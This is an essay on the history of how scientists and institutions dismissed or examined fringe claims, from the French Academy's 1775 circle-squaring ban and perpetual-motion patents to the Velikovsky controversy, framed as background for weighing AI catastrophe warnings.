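# How scientific communities have dismissed fringe claims, and what the record implies for warnings about AI

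## What it means to dismiss a claim without investigating it

Scientific communities receive more claims than their members have time to examine. Some come from people outside the profession and some from trained scientists who disagree with their colleagues, and specialists set many aside unread. A few claims that specialists once ridiculed, such as continental drift, are now accepted, but far more were never vindicated. Historians, sociologists and philosophers of science have studied both kinds, and their work bears on the current dispute over how much attention to give warnings that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe.

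### More claims than readers

Many physicists post their papers on arXiv, an online server, before a journal publishes them. *The Ecology of Fringe Science and its Bearing on Policy*, by the sociologists Collins, Bartlett and Reyes-Galindo (2016), reports that in about 2015 the server received around 8,000 new articles a month across all its subjects. The paper also describes a database in which dissident scientists list their own community, which held 2,290 names in 2014. Of these people, 249 listed relativity as an interest, 92 listed antigravity and 81 listed an expanding Earth.

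Nobody could test so many people's ideas one by one. Paul Ginsparg, who founded arXiv, told the sociologists that he borrowed a rule of thumb from journal editors, who ask whether each manuscript deserves a referee's time because referees are "a scarce resource". A paper that would fail this test stays out of arXiv's main sections. If its author has a conventional background, the moderators may move it to "general physics", which took about 30 papers a month when the specialist physics sections took about 3,500. In 2004 arXiv also began asking newcomers for sponsors who already posted there. Collins and colleagues describe these criteria as essentially social because they sort papers by whether the author belongs to the profession.

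Individual scientists do much the same. Collins asked physicists who study gravitational waves why they had ignored a published paper that questioned the basis of their work. They mentioned its style, its unfamiliar journal and author, and the staleness of anti-relativity papers in general. A reader can check these things in a minute, but they don't test the argument. They carry some information, since an author who knows a field tends to write like the people in it, but a sound claim from an outsider can fail the same checks. In *Fringe Theories*, the philosopher Gradowski (2024) reports that nearly all the successful fringe theories she has studied began with people from another field or from outside institutions altogether. Her finding can't show how often the quick checks go wrong, because it doesn't count the failed theories that outsiders also produced.

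According to Scientific American's *Is how to engage with the crackpot at the scientific meeting*, the professed norms of science are the source of the ideal that every idea, even a crackpot one, gets a fair hearing with rigorous criticism. Such a hearing is more than a quick check and takes hours of a specialist's time. Money and staff are also limited, and *What Should We Do in Science?* starts from the fact that these limits cap the number of research programmes scientists can begin or continue.

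### Five definitions

A **fringe claim** is a claim about the world that most specialists in the relevant field, at a given time, consider not worth taking seriously. The idea that birds sense the Earth's magnetic field was a fringe claim in 1879, when the biologist August Weismann called it absurd in the journal *Nature*. Biologists now accept it. The definition leaves open whether the claim is true. Gradowski also insists on a neutral definition, unlike writers who define fringe claims as false, and proposes to measure fringe status partly by how absent a theory is from its field's journals. Any such measure must specify a date. It must also specify a field, because specialists in neighbouring subjects can disagree about which claims deserve attention. *Delayed Gratification* recounts that when the Australian physician Barry Marshall told a meeting in Brussels he had found bacteria linked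 to stomach ulcers, many gastroenterologists scoffed, while microbiologists set up projects to find the bacteria.

**Dismissal without investigation** means setting a claim aside without reading the case for it or testing it. An examiner who returns the design of a perpetual motion machine without studying the drawings dismisses it in this sense. Dismissal of this kind is distinct from hostility. Gradowski arranges attitudes to fringe theories on a scale that runs from inattention and neglect through dismissal and denial to derision, where opponents find a theory offensive and try to suppress it. The tone of a rejection doesn't reliably show whether anyone investigated the claim, because a scientist can deride a claim after months of testing it or politely ignore it without reading it.

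**Rejection after testing** means setting a claim aside because it failed when someone examined the evidence or tried the experiment. Physicists did this with N-rays, a form of radiation that the French physicist René Blondlot announced in 1903. The term applies even if the test was poor.

**Pursuit** means spending effort to find out whether a claim is true. The microbiologists who looked for Marshall's bacteria were pursuing his claim, whether or not they believed it.

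**Vindication** means later acceptance of some or all of a claim's conclusion, evidence and mechanism. The German meteorologist Alfred Wegener, who argued from 1912 that continents drift, was partially vindicated. Geologists now agree that continents move, but Fano and Macchia write in *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener's Continental Drift in the Thirties* that plate tectonics, the theory geologists accept, is "quite different from Wegener's original theory".

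### Accepting a claim and pursuing it

In 1977, the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished between accepting a theory and pursuing it. To accept a theory, in his account, is to treat it "as if it were true". To pursue it is to work on it, and scientists often choose to work on theories that are "patently less acceptable, less worthy of belief, than their rivals". Fischer (2026) explains in *Scientific Promise* that a new theory has nearly always been tested less than the established one, so if scientists worked only on the best-supported theory, they could never gather the evidence a new one needs to compete. Philosophers call this the problem of innovation, and they answer it by arguing that the reasons for working on a theory differ from the reasons for believing it.

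It is harder to say what those reasons are. Laudan proposed that it is rational to pursue the line of research that is solving new problems faster than its rivals. His example was John Dalton's atomic theory. The older theory of elective affinities, which held that chemical elements combine more readily with some substances than with others, had a century of support and explained many reactions. Dalton's theory had serious problems, but it predicted that substances combine in fixed ratios, which gave chemists a programme of measurements to carry out. Fischer objects that a new theory's speed can't be measured until somebody has worked on it, and that person must have had other reasons to start. A theory that has solved problems quickly may also stop doing so at any time. Later philosophers have therefore looked at what a theory gives researchers to do next, such as an analogy to extend or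 a new experimental technique to apply.

*Rationally warranted promise* (2025) argues that some good reasons for working on an idea have no clear role in deciding whether to believe it, so the standards for pursuing an idea are not just a lower version of the standards for accepting it. For example, a poorly supported fringe claim may deserve a month's work if there is a clear and easy way to test it, while a better supported claim that nobody knows how to test may not.

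Gradowski uses a similar distinction to defend fringe research. She argues that scientists resist it partly because they confuse tolerating a theory with believing it, when minimal tolerance requires only that they not interfere with people who work on it. She answers the objection that resources are limited and few fringe theories succeed by saying that fringe researchers mostly fund their own work and that scientists would save the effort they now spend discouraging them. This reply is convincing for non-interference, which requires almost no effort. It is weaker for her more ambitious proposal, that specialists should work out the most charitable version of a fringe theory, because that takes reading and thought from people who have little time.

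### Seven cases and two questions

Whether specialists examined a claim at the time is a separate question from whether they accept it now. The table classifies seven well-known claims on both questions.

| Claim | Did specialists examine it at the time? | Do specialists accept it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Continental drift | Yes, after 1912; few published on it between 1930 and 1960 | Yes, with a different mechanism |
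| Handwashing by doctors prevents childbed fever | Yes; physicians debated it and some tried it | Yes |
| Bacteria cause stomach ulcers | Yes, from the 19th century to 1954 and again from the 1980s | Yes, as a main cause |
| N-rays | Yes | No |
| Cold fusion (nuclear fusion near room temperature) | Yes, intensively, from 1989 | No |
| Perpetual motion machines | Seldom one by one; physicists rely on well-tested laws of energy | No |
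| Parapsychology (telepathy and other psychic powers) | Yes, for about a century | No, for the most part |

Scientists considered the claims about N-rays, cold fusion, handwashing and the ulcer bacterium, although the usual account is that they ignored all four, rightly in the first two cases and wrongly in the last two. Laboratories tried to reproduce N-rays and cold fusion, and the two claims lost their standing because those attempts failed, so neither case supports refusing to investigate. Physicians resisted the claims about handwashing and the ulcer bacterium, some stubbornly, but they had heard the argument, and some had tried the method or looked for the microbe.

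The response to continental drift was also more mixed than the popular account suggests. In Discover's *Continental Drift*, the experts of Wegener's time dismissed his theory as pseudoscience and joked about "moving crust disease". Some did mock it, but *The Reaction in Continental Europe to Wegener's Theory of Continental Drift* (2007) found that opinion in Germany ranged from emotional rejection by prominent scientists to active acceptance of drift as a new concept to test in various fields of geology.

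No claim in the table fits the popular story, in which specialists refuse to investigate a claim that turns out to be true. Perpetual motion is the only one they have mostly dismissed without investigating, and those refusals have done no known harm. But seven famous cases are weak evidence, and a claim that nobody examined leaves few records for historians. Gradowski describes a possible example of the popular story in "milky seas", stretches of glowing ocean that sailors reported 235 times between 1915 and 1993. She writes that scientists routinely attributed the reports to hallucination until 2005, when researchers confirmed the phenomenon in old satellite images.

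The dates in the table suggest another kind of loss, caused by the long silence after an examination had gone against a claim. Geologists debated drift and then published little on it for thirty years. Medical researchers studied stomach bacteria for decades, but most gave up after 1954, when a large study by the gastroenterologist E. D. Palmer appeared to show that there were none.

### Truth, reasonableness and the worth of checking

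People arguing about dismissed claims tend to conflate three questions that can have different answers: whether the claim is true, whether the community was reasonable given the evidence it had, and whether the claim was worth checking.

People can have good reasons to doubt a claim that is true. In *Throwing the book at bad ideas*, Ball (2015) gives the example of the quantum, the idea that energy comes in discrete packets. Max Planck treated it as a mathematical convenience when he introduced it. The idea conflicted with Newtonian physics, which worked very well, and according to Ball, there was no widely accepted evidence that it was a basic property of nature until Einstein's work on the heat capacity of solids in 1907.

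A false claim can also be worth checking. Cold fusion would have offered a new source of energy if it had been real, and testing it took only some weeks of laboratory time.

The case of the ulcer bacterium shows that a claim can be reasonable to reject and still worth investigating. Scholars who agree that the bacterial hypothesis was true still disagree about whether researchers were right to drop it in the 1950s. The philosopher Kevin Zollman wrote in 2010 that one can hardly criticise them for dropping it after Palmer's study, since they had followed the rules. Šešelja and Straßer, in *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease*, reply that the study had more influence than its methods justified and that the hypothesis still deserved work. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) returns to the more basic question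 of whether Palmer's study was the main reason researchers gave up. Someone who agrees with Zollman that it was reasonable to disbelieve the hypothesis could still think a few laboratories should have kept working on it. Fischer similarly argues that Marshall's early theory was worth pursuing in the 1980s, even though most research still favoured stomach acid as the cause and accepting the theory would have been premature.

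Fischer notes that a community can have good reason to want a claim checked even if no particular member has good reason to check it, for lack of the right training or equipment. Gradowski points out that an academic who openly investigates a fringe hypothesis, even as a sceptic, also risks their career. A claim can therefore go unexamined for years even though many specialists would be glad to see someone else's results.

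The cases that follow are ordered roughly by how much effort went into handling the fringe claim, from least to most. Academies and patent offices that refuse whole classes of claims come first, then campaigns to mark a claim as unscientific, long disputes within geology and medicine, laboratory tests, official commissions, and a century of experiments on psychic powers. Warnings of AI catastrophe come after these and are compared with them.

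## Standing refusals by academies and patent offices

A standing refusal is an institution's announced rule against examining any claim of a given kind. The best-documented example dates from 3 May 1775, when the members of the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris voted to stop receiving or examining papers on squaring the circle. Jacob (2005), in *Interdire la quadrature du cercle à l'Académie*, reconstructed the vote and the decades before it from the Academy's minutes and archived papers.

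Squaring a circle means constructing a square of exactly the same area with only a ruler and a compass. For a circle of radius 1, this requires constructing a side of length √π. Ferdinand Lindemann proved in 1882 that this is impossible, so the Academy had no proof when it refused to look at attempts 107 years earlier.

### The vote of 1775

The paper that prompted the vote came from Dufé de la Frainaye, a valet to the duke of Orléans, whose earlier attempt the Academy had severely criticised in 1772. He claimed that π is exactly 256/81, or about 3.1605. Archimedes had shown some two thousand years earlier that π lies between 3 10/71 and 3 1/7 (about 3.1408 and 3.1429), so an examiner could see at once that La Frainaye's value was too large. His calculation relied on his own rule that the square root of a number is one eighth of that number, which is true of no positive number except 64.

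Jacob counts more than 300 papers on the subject sent to the Academy since 1686, and has identified about 150 authors, among them priests, soldiers, a lawyer and a physician. Few people were available to read them. Under its rules, the Academy met twice a week for about two hours, and its three mathematical classes (geometry, astronomy and mechanics) had seven working places each (Chabot, Passeron and colleagues, 2022, *Introduction générale des éditeurs*).

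The Academy published four reasons for its decision, in a text that the mathematician Ernest William Hobson credits to the marquis de Condorcet. One reason drew on arguments by James Gregory and Isaac Newton that no general method can square every sector of a circle. The Academy inferred that the whole circle could not be squared either. This was plausible but not proven, because it might be possible to square a particular area even if no method works for every sector. Lützen (2014), in *17th century arguments for the impossibility of the indefinite and the definite*, therefore treats the general problem and the problem of the whole circle as separate questions.

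The Academy also said that more than 70 years of experience had convinced its members that criticism never persuaded the people who submitted solutions. It wanted to end a popular rumour that governments had promised large rewards for a solution. Finally, it argued on humanitarian grounds that the obsession had ruined several families and that a public declaration might discourage others.

Jacob checked these claims against the archive and found that the rumour did circulate, although only about a tenth of the authors asked for a reward. She traces much of the rumour to a magistrate, Rouillé de Meslay, who left the Academy money for two prizes, one on the workings of the universe and one on navigation and finding longitude at sea. In 1717 a literary newspaper wrongly reported that his will also paid for work on squaring the circle, and authors claimed the money for decades. Chabot and colleagues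 list the subjects the Academy set for the first prize, including tides, magnets and the motion of the Moon.

The humanitarian reason was exaggerated. In *De la quadrature du cercle au siècle des Lumières*, Jacob found that only about ten of the 150 authors behaved unreasonably in defending their work. One of the ten was Jacques Mathulon, a physician in Lyon who deposited a large sum with a notary for anyone who could prove him wrong. The academician François Nicole proved him wrong in 1727. Jacob recounts that Mathulon disputed the payment until a court awarded the money to the poor, because Nicole had given up his claim in favour of the city's hospital.

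### Teaching the authors or ignoring them

The members disagreed for 25 years about whether reports on these papers did any good. Jean d'Alembert, the mathematician who edited the *Encyclopédie* with Denis Diderot, thought they were useless. Between 1742 and 1745 he wrote six negative reports on ten successive papers by a monk named Ancelot, all of which contained the same mistake. After that he wrote very little about such papers. In 1746 he dismissed one by noting on the manuscript that it was worthless, and in 1750 he took 87 days to write a four-line report, when other examiners took about ten days on average.

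Edme-Sébastien Jeaurat, Étienne Bézout and Alexandre Pingré wanted to teach the authors. In 1767 Pingré wrote four pages on a formula by a man named Chimoni. He tried it on three arcs and obtained 3.1417, 3.1425 and 3.1463 for π, the smallest arc giving the best value. He thus showed Chimoni that the formula was an approximation that improves as the arc shrinks. Bézout patiently summarised the work of an author who believed in three kinds of circle, each with its own value of π.

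The archive mostly supports d'Alembert's doubts that teaching worked. The mathematician Alexis Clairaut met many times with Robert Basselin, a philosophy professor, and located the exact step where his argument failed, but Basselin sent in another paper. The astronomer Cassini explained the problem by letter to a lawyer named Seguin, who admitted that he had only vague notions of geometry and then submitted a new solution. These cases may make teaching look less effective than it was, since an author persuaded by a report would have had no reason to write again and would have left little trace.

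The Academy gradually put less effort into examining papers on squaring the circle before it stopped examining them altogether. It appointed four or five examiners for a learned subject but never more than two for a circle-squaring paper, and from 1745 usually one. Nicole computed tables of polygons drawn inside and outside a circle, so that an examiner could reject a value of π by looking it up. Reports became ruder, and some papers got no answer. In 1754, a third of the papers that the Academy left without a report were about squaring the circle. That year Jean-Étienne Montucla published a history of the problem to discourage new attempts, but it was too difficult for the people he hoped to reach.

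For more than ten years Jeaurat wrote nearly all the reports himself. Jacob thinks Jeaurat's willingness to do this explains why the ban came so late. In 1775 Jeaurat took over the Academy's astronomical almanac and had much less time, and several of the most combative authors were pressing their claims in the same years. The ban's timing therefore had more to do with workload than with any mathematical discovery. Johann Lambert had proved in 1768 that π is irrational, meaning it is not a ratio of two whole numbers, but few people had noticed. His proof would not have settled the matter anyway, because √2 is also irrational and is easy to construct.

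### Was the Academy justified?

Jacob calls the vote an authoritarian decision without a clearly stated theoretical basis, and argues that it really rested on a near-unanimous belief among mathematicians that the problem had no solution. The Academy had already expressed this belief in print in 1701, writing that geometers would long ago have declared the problem impossible if they were willing to settle for strong probability.

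That belief was a reasonable guide to spending time, though it was not a proof. Arithmetic could expose errors in any exact fraction offered for π, and the Academy had done this some 150 times in written reports. Overlooking a correct solution would also have mattered little in practice, since mathematicians already knew π to over a hundred digits. The problem's main value was theoretical, and the credit went to the people who proved that no construction exists.

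The ban did not shut those people out. In 1777 the academician Jacques Cousin reported on a paper, "On the impossibility of squaring the circle", and found it to be nonsense about round, indivisible points. Jacob suggests that the title had raised hopes of a real proof. She also suggests that the ban may have done some harm a century later, when Charles Hermite, who had proved a similar result about e, declined to attempt π, perhaps because he feared reviving an old demon. Hermite does not give that reason in the remark she quotes, and Lindemann soon proved the result for π.

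The protests came from the authors and their allies. Dumont, a notary, had already complained in February 1775 that an academy founded to advance the sciences must at least acknowledge the letters it received. After the ban, the journalist Simon Linguet compared the Academy to a synod that refuses to answer questions from its own clergy. He and the inventor Vausenville also accused it of hiding the prize money, and in 1779 Vausenville sued for 150,000 livres. Jacob found no scholar in Europe who objected. The academician Jean-Sylvain Bailly had answered the complaint about fairness in 1769. He said the Academy should listen to everyone, but that if authors could demand new examiners, every member would have to take a turn before the authors were convinced.

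Lyon's academy copied the rule in 1783, but the rumour of a prize persisted for many years afterwards. According to Scientific American's *Perpetual Motion*, many Americans in 1852 still believed that the French Academy and the Royal Society offered great prizes for squaring the circle and for perpetual motion. The American consul in Paris had written to the Academy to ask about one of them.

### Perpetual motion before and after the conservation of energy

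The minutes of 3 May mention only squaring the circle. Hobson notes that the published decision also covered two other ancient problems, doubling the cube and trisecting the angle, as well as perpetual motion machines. These are supposed to run for ever, or to do work without any source of energy.

The Academy argued from mechanics that, even without friction, a force can only produce an effect equal to its cause, so a finite force cannot do unlimited work. This was a good argument, but able people had doubted it. Hiscox (1927) names Bernoulli and 's Gravesande among the mathematicians who thought perpetual motion possible, and Papin and Desaguliers among those who did not. The Academy also objected that the search was expensive and had consumed the fortunes of capable mechanics.

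In the 1840s Julius Mayer, James Joule and Hermann von Helmholtz worked out the conservation of energy, the principle that energy changes form but its total stays the same. Garrett (1989), in *Perpetuum mobile*, thinks it was no coincidence that engineers badly wanted new sources of power at the time. The principle changed the grounds for refusing perpetual motion machines. Before it, an inventor could answer an argument about weights and levers by saying that his machine used magnets or heat. Conservation of energy applies to all of these, so a physicist can know that a design fails without finding the faulty part. A second principle, that heat does not flow by itself from cold bodies to hot ones, rules out machines that would run on the warmth of their surroundings.

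Many attempts to build perpetual motion machines had also failed. Henry Dircks, a London engineer, filled 599 pages with them in 1861 and published a second volume in 1870, according to a history of the subject republished by Project Gutenberg.

### How patent offices handle impossible machines

A patent office cannot refuse to consider an application, because the applicant has a legal right to a decision. Patent examiners have instead made refusal easier. In the United States, they do not ordinarily ask an inventor for a working model, but their official guidance makes an exception for perpetual motion. American law also protects only useful inventions, and a machine that cannot do what its inventor claims is not useful. An examiner who doubts a device on these grounds must give reasons, and the applicant can then reply with evidence. British examiners can refuse such machines because an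 invention must be capable of industrial application. Under their manual, anything that would operate contrary to well-established physical laws fails this requirement.

A model on its own proves little, so an examiner needs a measurement of the energy going in and coming out. In the 1810s Charles Redheffer charged Americans to see a perpetual motion machine that ran very well. BBVA OpenMind's *The perpetual motion machine an impossible dream* recounts that the steamboat builder Robert Fulton exposed the fraud by finding an old man in an upstairs room turning the machine by hand.

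In 1979 the American inventor Joseph Newman applied for a patent on a motor that he said delivered more energy than it drew from its batteries. The patent office rejected it as a perpetual motion machine, and Newman sued. The court appointed an independent expert, a former head of the patent office, who concluded that the evidence favoured Newman. The judge did not accept this conclusion and had the National Bureau of Standards, the federal measurement laboratory, test the motor. In June 1986 the bureau reported that the motor's output was no greater than its input, and in *Newman v. Quigg* (1989) the appeals court upheld the refusal.

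The office had reached the right answer years earlier, and with far less effort, from its general argument. The expert's mistake shows how a case-by-case hearing can go wrong. In judging the testimony for one machine, he gave too little weight to what physicists knew about machines in general.

*In re Swartz* (2000) rested on different grounds. Mitchell Swartz had applied for a patent on a process related to cold fusion. No law of physics as general as the conservation of energy forbids fusion, so the patent office relied on published reports that other laboratories could not reproduce the effect. The court agreed that Swartz had not overcome this evidence. Such a refusal depends on the quality of past experiments, and a convincing new experiment could undo it.

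### A refusal that may have cost something

Around 1840 the French Academy of Medicine refused to consider animal magnetism any further. The physician Franz Mesmer's theory was that a healer can cure people by directing an invisible fluid through their bodies. A royal commission had already rejected the idea of this fluid in 1784, but magnetisers had since become interested in the trance their methods produced, in which some patients seemed to feel no pain.

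The Academy examined animal magnetism before refusing to consider it further. A committee worked on it for about five years, and in 1831 its spokesman, Henri Husson, read a favourable report that accepted some of the phenomena, including several that nobody now believes. The Academy did not publish it. A second committee tested new subjects, and in 1837 Frédéric Dubois reported against them. One member, Claude Burdin, then offered a prize to anyone who could read without using their eyes, and nobody won it. After this the Academy stopped considering the subject and, by the usual account, classed it with perpetual motion and the squaring of the circle.

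The comparison was poor. The Academy had good evidence against the fluid and against reading through blindfolds, but that evidence didn't show whether the trance was real. In November 1841 James Braid, a surgeon in Manchester, watched a travelling magnetiser and began his own experiments. He found that people entered a similar state by staring at a bright object, without a magnetiser or any fluid. His experiments separated the real phenomenon from the false explanation. He called the state hypnotism and published a book on it in 1843, about three years after the French refusal.

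It is harder to show that the refusal delayed anyone. The longest delay that could be attributed to it is about four decades, until 1882, when the neurologist Jean-Martin Charcot presented his work on hypnosis to the Academy of Sciences and made the subject respectable in France. But the surgeon Paul Broca had already reported an operation under hypnosis to that academy in 1859, and it attracted little lasting interest. By then ether and chloroform, in use since the late 1840s, had removed the most practical reason to study hypnosis. Britain had no such rule, yet the medical section of the British Association declined to hear Braid's paper in 1842. The French refusal probably discouraged some physicians in France, but we can only guess how much time they would have saved without it.

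### When a refusal is safe

The other refusals were safe because each rested on an argument that applied to every claim in the class. Conservation of energy, for example, counts against any perpetual motion machine, whatever its parts. The French physicians had no such argument. "Animal magnetism" was a label for a theory, a set of stage feats and a medical observation, and the evidence against the first two did not apply to the third. An institution considering a ban can check whether it has such an argument by asking if its best objection would still hold should the claimant give up their explanation and keep only their results.

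A long run of failures matters most when the general argument against a claim is incomplete, as it was in Paris in 1775. Someone must have examined those failures, since the Academy would have learned nothing about a 301st paper from 300 it had not read. On animal magnetism, the physicians had one favourable and one unfavourable report, which is a reason to design a better test.

Even a well-founded refusal can be wrong, so claimants also need an easy way to have it reconsidered. A patent applicant can bring a device to be measured, and a mathematician in 1777 could still have a proof of impossibility read. The test should require little from the institution and leave most of the work to the claimant. Braid's demonstration would have met that standard, since it needed only a willing subject, a bright object and a few minutes.

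## Velikovsky and the marking of claims as outside science

In 1950 a number of American scientists put pressure on a publisher over *Worlds in Collision*, a popular book by Immanuel Velikovsky, a Russian-born psychoanalyst who had come to the United States in 1939. Several of them condemned the book before it was in the shops. They went further than the Paris Academy, which had only declined to read certain papers.

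### What the book claimed

Velikovsky compared myths, scriptures and chronicles from around the world and concluded that they described real events in the sky. In his account, Jupiter threw out a giant comet that passed close to the Earth in about 1500 BC, at the time of the biblical Exodus, causing the plagues of Egypt and parting the sea. About fifty years later it returned and disturbed the Earth's rotation, so that the Sun seemed to stand still for Joshua. The comet eventually knocked Mars off course, which brought Mars near the Earth in the eighth and seventh centuries BC. The comet itself became the planet Venus.

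Astronomers had several reasons to think this impossible. Venus has about four fifths of the Earth's mass, and anything leaving Jupiter needs a speed of about 60 kilometres per second. The energy required (½mv²) is around 9 × 10³³ joules, roughly what the Sun gives off in nine months. A body thrown from Jupiter past the Earth would also follow a stretched orbit that kept returning it towards Jupiter. Venus has the most nearly circular orbit of any planet, and nobody knew of a process that could have rounded it in three thousand years. The gravity of a passing planet also could not stop the Earth's spin and then restart it at almost the same rate.

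Velikovsky knew that his story conflicted with Newton's mechanics. In a 1946 pamphlet, *Cosmos Without Gravitation*, he argued that electric and magnetic forces govern the planets' motions. Accepting this would have meant replacing a theory that predicted eclipses to within seconds with one that predicted no orbits.

### The letters to Macmillan

Harlow Shapley, director of the Harvard College Observatory, became the book's best-known opponent. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Some Should Not Be Heard* (1977), which is hostile to him, he refused to read Velikovsky's work and told a colleague who had read it that the conclusions were "pretty obviously based on incompetent data". But he did know something of the argument, since even velikovsky.info, a site sympathetic to Velikovsky, notes that he had received the pamphlet from its author.

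In January 1950 *Harper's Magazine* ran an admiring preview of Velikovsky's book, written by the journalist Eric Larrabee. On 18 January Shapley wrote to the Macmillan Company, which was about to publish the book and also sold textbooks to universities. In the letter, which the Velikovsky Archive reproduces, he welcomed a rumour that Macmillan might drop the book but conceded that what the firm published was none of his business. The Astrophysics Spectator, which defends Shapley, interprets the letter as a plea for Macmillan to have experts check the manuscript.

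James Putnam, the editor responsible, answered on 24 January that the rumour was unfounded. He said Macmillan was publishing the book "not as a scientific publication" but as a theory that scholars ought to hear about. Shapley replied the next day that it would be interesting to see in a year whether the book had damaged the firm's reputation. He added that publication would cut him off from Macmillan unless Putnam could assure him that the firm had often done such things without harm.

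Hostile reviews began before the book came out on 3 April. The Crimson accuses Shapley of encouraging his Harvard colleague Cecilia Payne-Gaposchkin to write a slanderous review of a book she had not read. The Astrophysics Spectator describes the same article, in *The Reporter*, as a rebuttal of Larrabee's preview. Both descriptions can be true, because Payne-Gaposchkin could not yet have bought the book but could answer the preview's summary of its claims. That summary was enough to judge whether Venus could have come out of Jupiter, though a poor basis for judging how Velikovsky handled Babylonian texts. She later criticised the book itself.

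Velikovsky's defenders were no more careful. *Velikovsky's Worlds in Collision* (2012) recounts that the columnist George Sokolsky called Velikovsky's book "fantastic" and denounced the scientists as bullies after reading only the excerpts in *Collier's*.

Meanwhile, other scientists were writing to Macmillan. *Alice Gregory Reviews Michael D. Gordin's "The Pseudoscience Wars"* quotes one of the letters that the historian Michael Gordin found in the archives, which called the book "a new low in the ethics of the publishing business!" Much of the anger was about the book being labelled as science. Linda Hall Library's *Immanuel Velikovsky* explains that Macmillan had listed it in its science catalogue for spring 1950, despite what Putnam had told Shapley, and that scientists asked how they could trust the textbooks of a firm whose editors took Velikovsky for a scientist. Some threatened to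 stop using those textbooks.

Macmillan gave way in June and transferred the book to Doubleday, which had no textbook division to protect. *Time* reported that Macmillan had offered no official explanation for giving up a bestseller. Macmillan also dismissed Putnam, and the American Museum of Natural History in New York dismissed Gordon Atwater, the head of its planetarium, who had praised the book in print and had been planning a show about it.

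### Which parts of the story are disputed

The Crimson writes that Macmillan fired two editors. It seems to have counted Atwater as one of them, although he worked for the museum. Velikovsky's supporters attribute both dismissals to the book. The timing makes this plausible, but they are also the main source for the claim.

Sources disagree more seriously about the boycott. Velikovsky.info says Shapley threatened to organise one, while the Crimson says he threatened to end Harvard's dealings with Macmillan's textbook division. Shapley vigorously denied trying to stop publication. His January letters support something between these accusations and his denial. He said he would personally break with the firm and told Putnam that the firm's reputation was at risk, but he didn't ask anyone to join him. According to Linda Hall Library, not many people called for a boycott, but enough did to frighten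 Macmillan. A few letters from professors who choose textbooks could have done that without anyone organising them.

Accounts also differ on whether scientists suppressed the book. Ralph Juergens, an engineer who supported Velikovsky, calls the boycott "a partially successful attempt to suppress the work" in *Minds in Chaos*. But the boycott did not keep the book from readers. Gregory notes that *Worlds in Collision* was selling a thousand copies a week while the protests arrived, and it went on selling well at Doubleday. *The day Venus hit the Earth*, in Princeton Alumni Weekly, summarises Gordin's view that the ideas gained wide attention partly because real scientists attacked them so loudly. This is plausible, but the magazine previews had already made the book famous, so nobody can say how many sales the scientists caused. They certainly gave Velikovsky a story of persecution. He compared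 himself to Galileo, and for the next thirty years his supporters could respond to objections about the orbit of Venus by discussing the behaviour of astronomers instead.

*The Pseudoscience Wars* also offers a reason why scientists reacted so much more strongly to Velikovsky than to other eccentric authors. In 1948 the Soviet government had imposed Trofim Lysenko's false biology on its geneticists. Gordin argues that American scientists had this example in mind and feared what could happen if the public or politicians, rather than specialists, decided which theories were sound.

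### Why correct predictions did not rescue the theory

The dispute revived when some of Velikovsky's statements turned out to be right. In a 1953 lecture at Princeton, he had suggested that Jupiter might give off radio noise, and in 1955 astronomers detected it by accident. He had also written that Venus must be hot, because it was young and had been through violent encounters. Most astronomers expected a cooler planet. Radio measurements from 1956 and the Mariner 2 spacecraft in December 1962 indicated a surface temperature of several hundred degrees.

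That month the physicist Valentin Bargmann and the astronomer Lloyd Motz published a letter in *Science* in which they asked colleagues to credit Velikovsky with both predictions and to re-examine his other conclusions objectively. They also said they disagreed with his theories. In September 1963 the political scientist Alfred de Grazia devoted an issue of his journal, *American Behavioral Scientist*, to the affair, and argued that scientists had protected their authority instead of weighing the evidence.

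The two predictions deserved credit, but they gave the theory little support. A correct prediction favours one theory over another only if the other made the result less likely. In 1940 the astronomer Rupert Wildt calculated that the carbon dioxide in Venus's atmosphere would trap enough heat to raise the surface above the boiling point of water. Ordinary physics could therefore explain a hot Venus without any comet. Trapped sunlight can also keep a planet hot indefinitely, as it does Venus, whereas a planet still hot from its birth should be cooling.

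The radio noise was even less relevant to the central claim. Charged particles moving in Jupiter's magnetic field produce it, and they would whether or not Jupiter had ever expelled another planet. Velikovsky had guessed correctly that electromagnetism matters in the solar system, but that doesn't mean it can move Venus between orbits.

Velikovsky also made many predictions, most of them without numbers. *More Velikovsky Paraphernalia* (2012) describes a leaflet that his admirers in Texas circulated in July 1971. It credited him with at least eight successful predictions about the Moon, drawn from the book and from letters, lectures and articles of 1967 to 1969. Nobody can judge such a list without also counting the failures. For instance, he expected the clouds of Venus to contain hydrocarbons, but they consist mainly of sulphuric acid.

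The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) gave Velikovsky a public hearing in San Francisco in February 1974. The astronomer Carl Sagan went through the physics, and J. Derral Mulholland, a specialist in celestial mechanics, explained why the planets could not have moved as the book required. Peter Huber, a mathematician who read cuneiform, used ancient records, the kind of evidence Velikovsky relied on, to show that people in Mesopotamia had recorded Venus long before 1500 BC. According to De Grazia's account on velikovsky.info, the audience of 1,400 gave Velikovsky a standing ovation. The session changed few of his followers' minds, and the Paris examiners had found much the same with circle-squarers. But it produced a book of detailed criticism that undecided readers could consult, which the letters of 1950 had not.

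### Polanyi's defence of rejecting the book unread

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, thought that de Grazia had misunderstood how science works. In his 1967 essay *The Growth of Science in Society*, he granted that scientists had rejected Velikovsky's book without properly examining it, but argued that they were entitled to do so.

Polanyi's argument starts with how little any scientist can check. A chemist can judge work in their own specialty and, less well, in neighbouring ones. People in those specialties can judge the ones next to them, and so on across science. Each scientist can therefore rely on results they could not assess, because people in between share standards with both sides. Journals have to keep out work that falls below those standards, or readers could no longer trust work outside their own field. This sorting depends mostly on plausibility, meaning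 how well a claim fits what scientists already believe about the world. Polanyi thought that experienced researchers judge plausibility largely by a trained sense that they can't fully put into rules.

He liked to cite a letter in *Nature* reporting that the gestation periods of animals, from rabbits to cows, were multiples of π. The figures agreed well. No biologist took this as evidence of a connection or felt obliged to collect more figures, because nothing known about pregnancy could link it to the geometry of circles.

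Polanyi had suffered from this kind of judgement. Between 1914 and 1916 he developed a theory of adsorption, in which gas molecules collect on the surface of a solid such as charcoal. He proposed that the solid's attraction extends some distance beyond its surface, so that the gas forms a thick, compressed layer. Compressing a gas at temperature T from pressure p to the pressure pₛ at which it turns liquid takes work equal to RT ln(pₛ/p), where R is the gas constant. Polanyi held that this work is the same at every temperature for a given volume of adsorbed gas. A chemist could therefore measure adsorption at one temperature and calculate it for another, and the calculations agreed with experiment.

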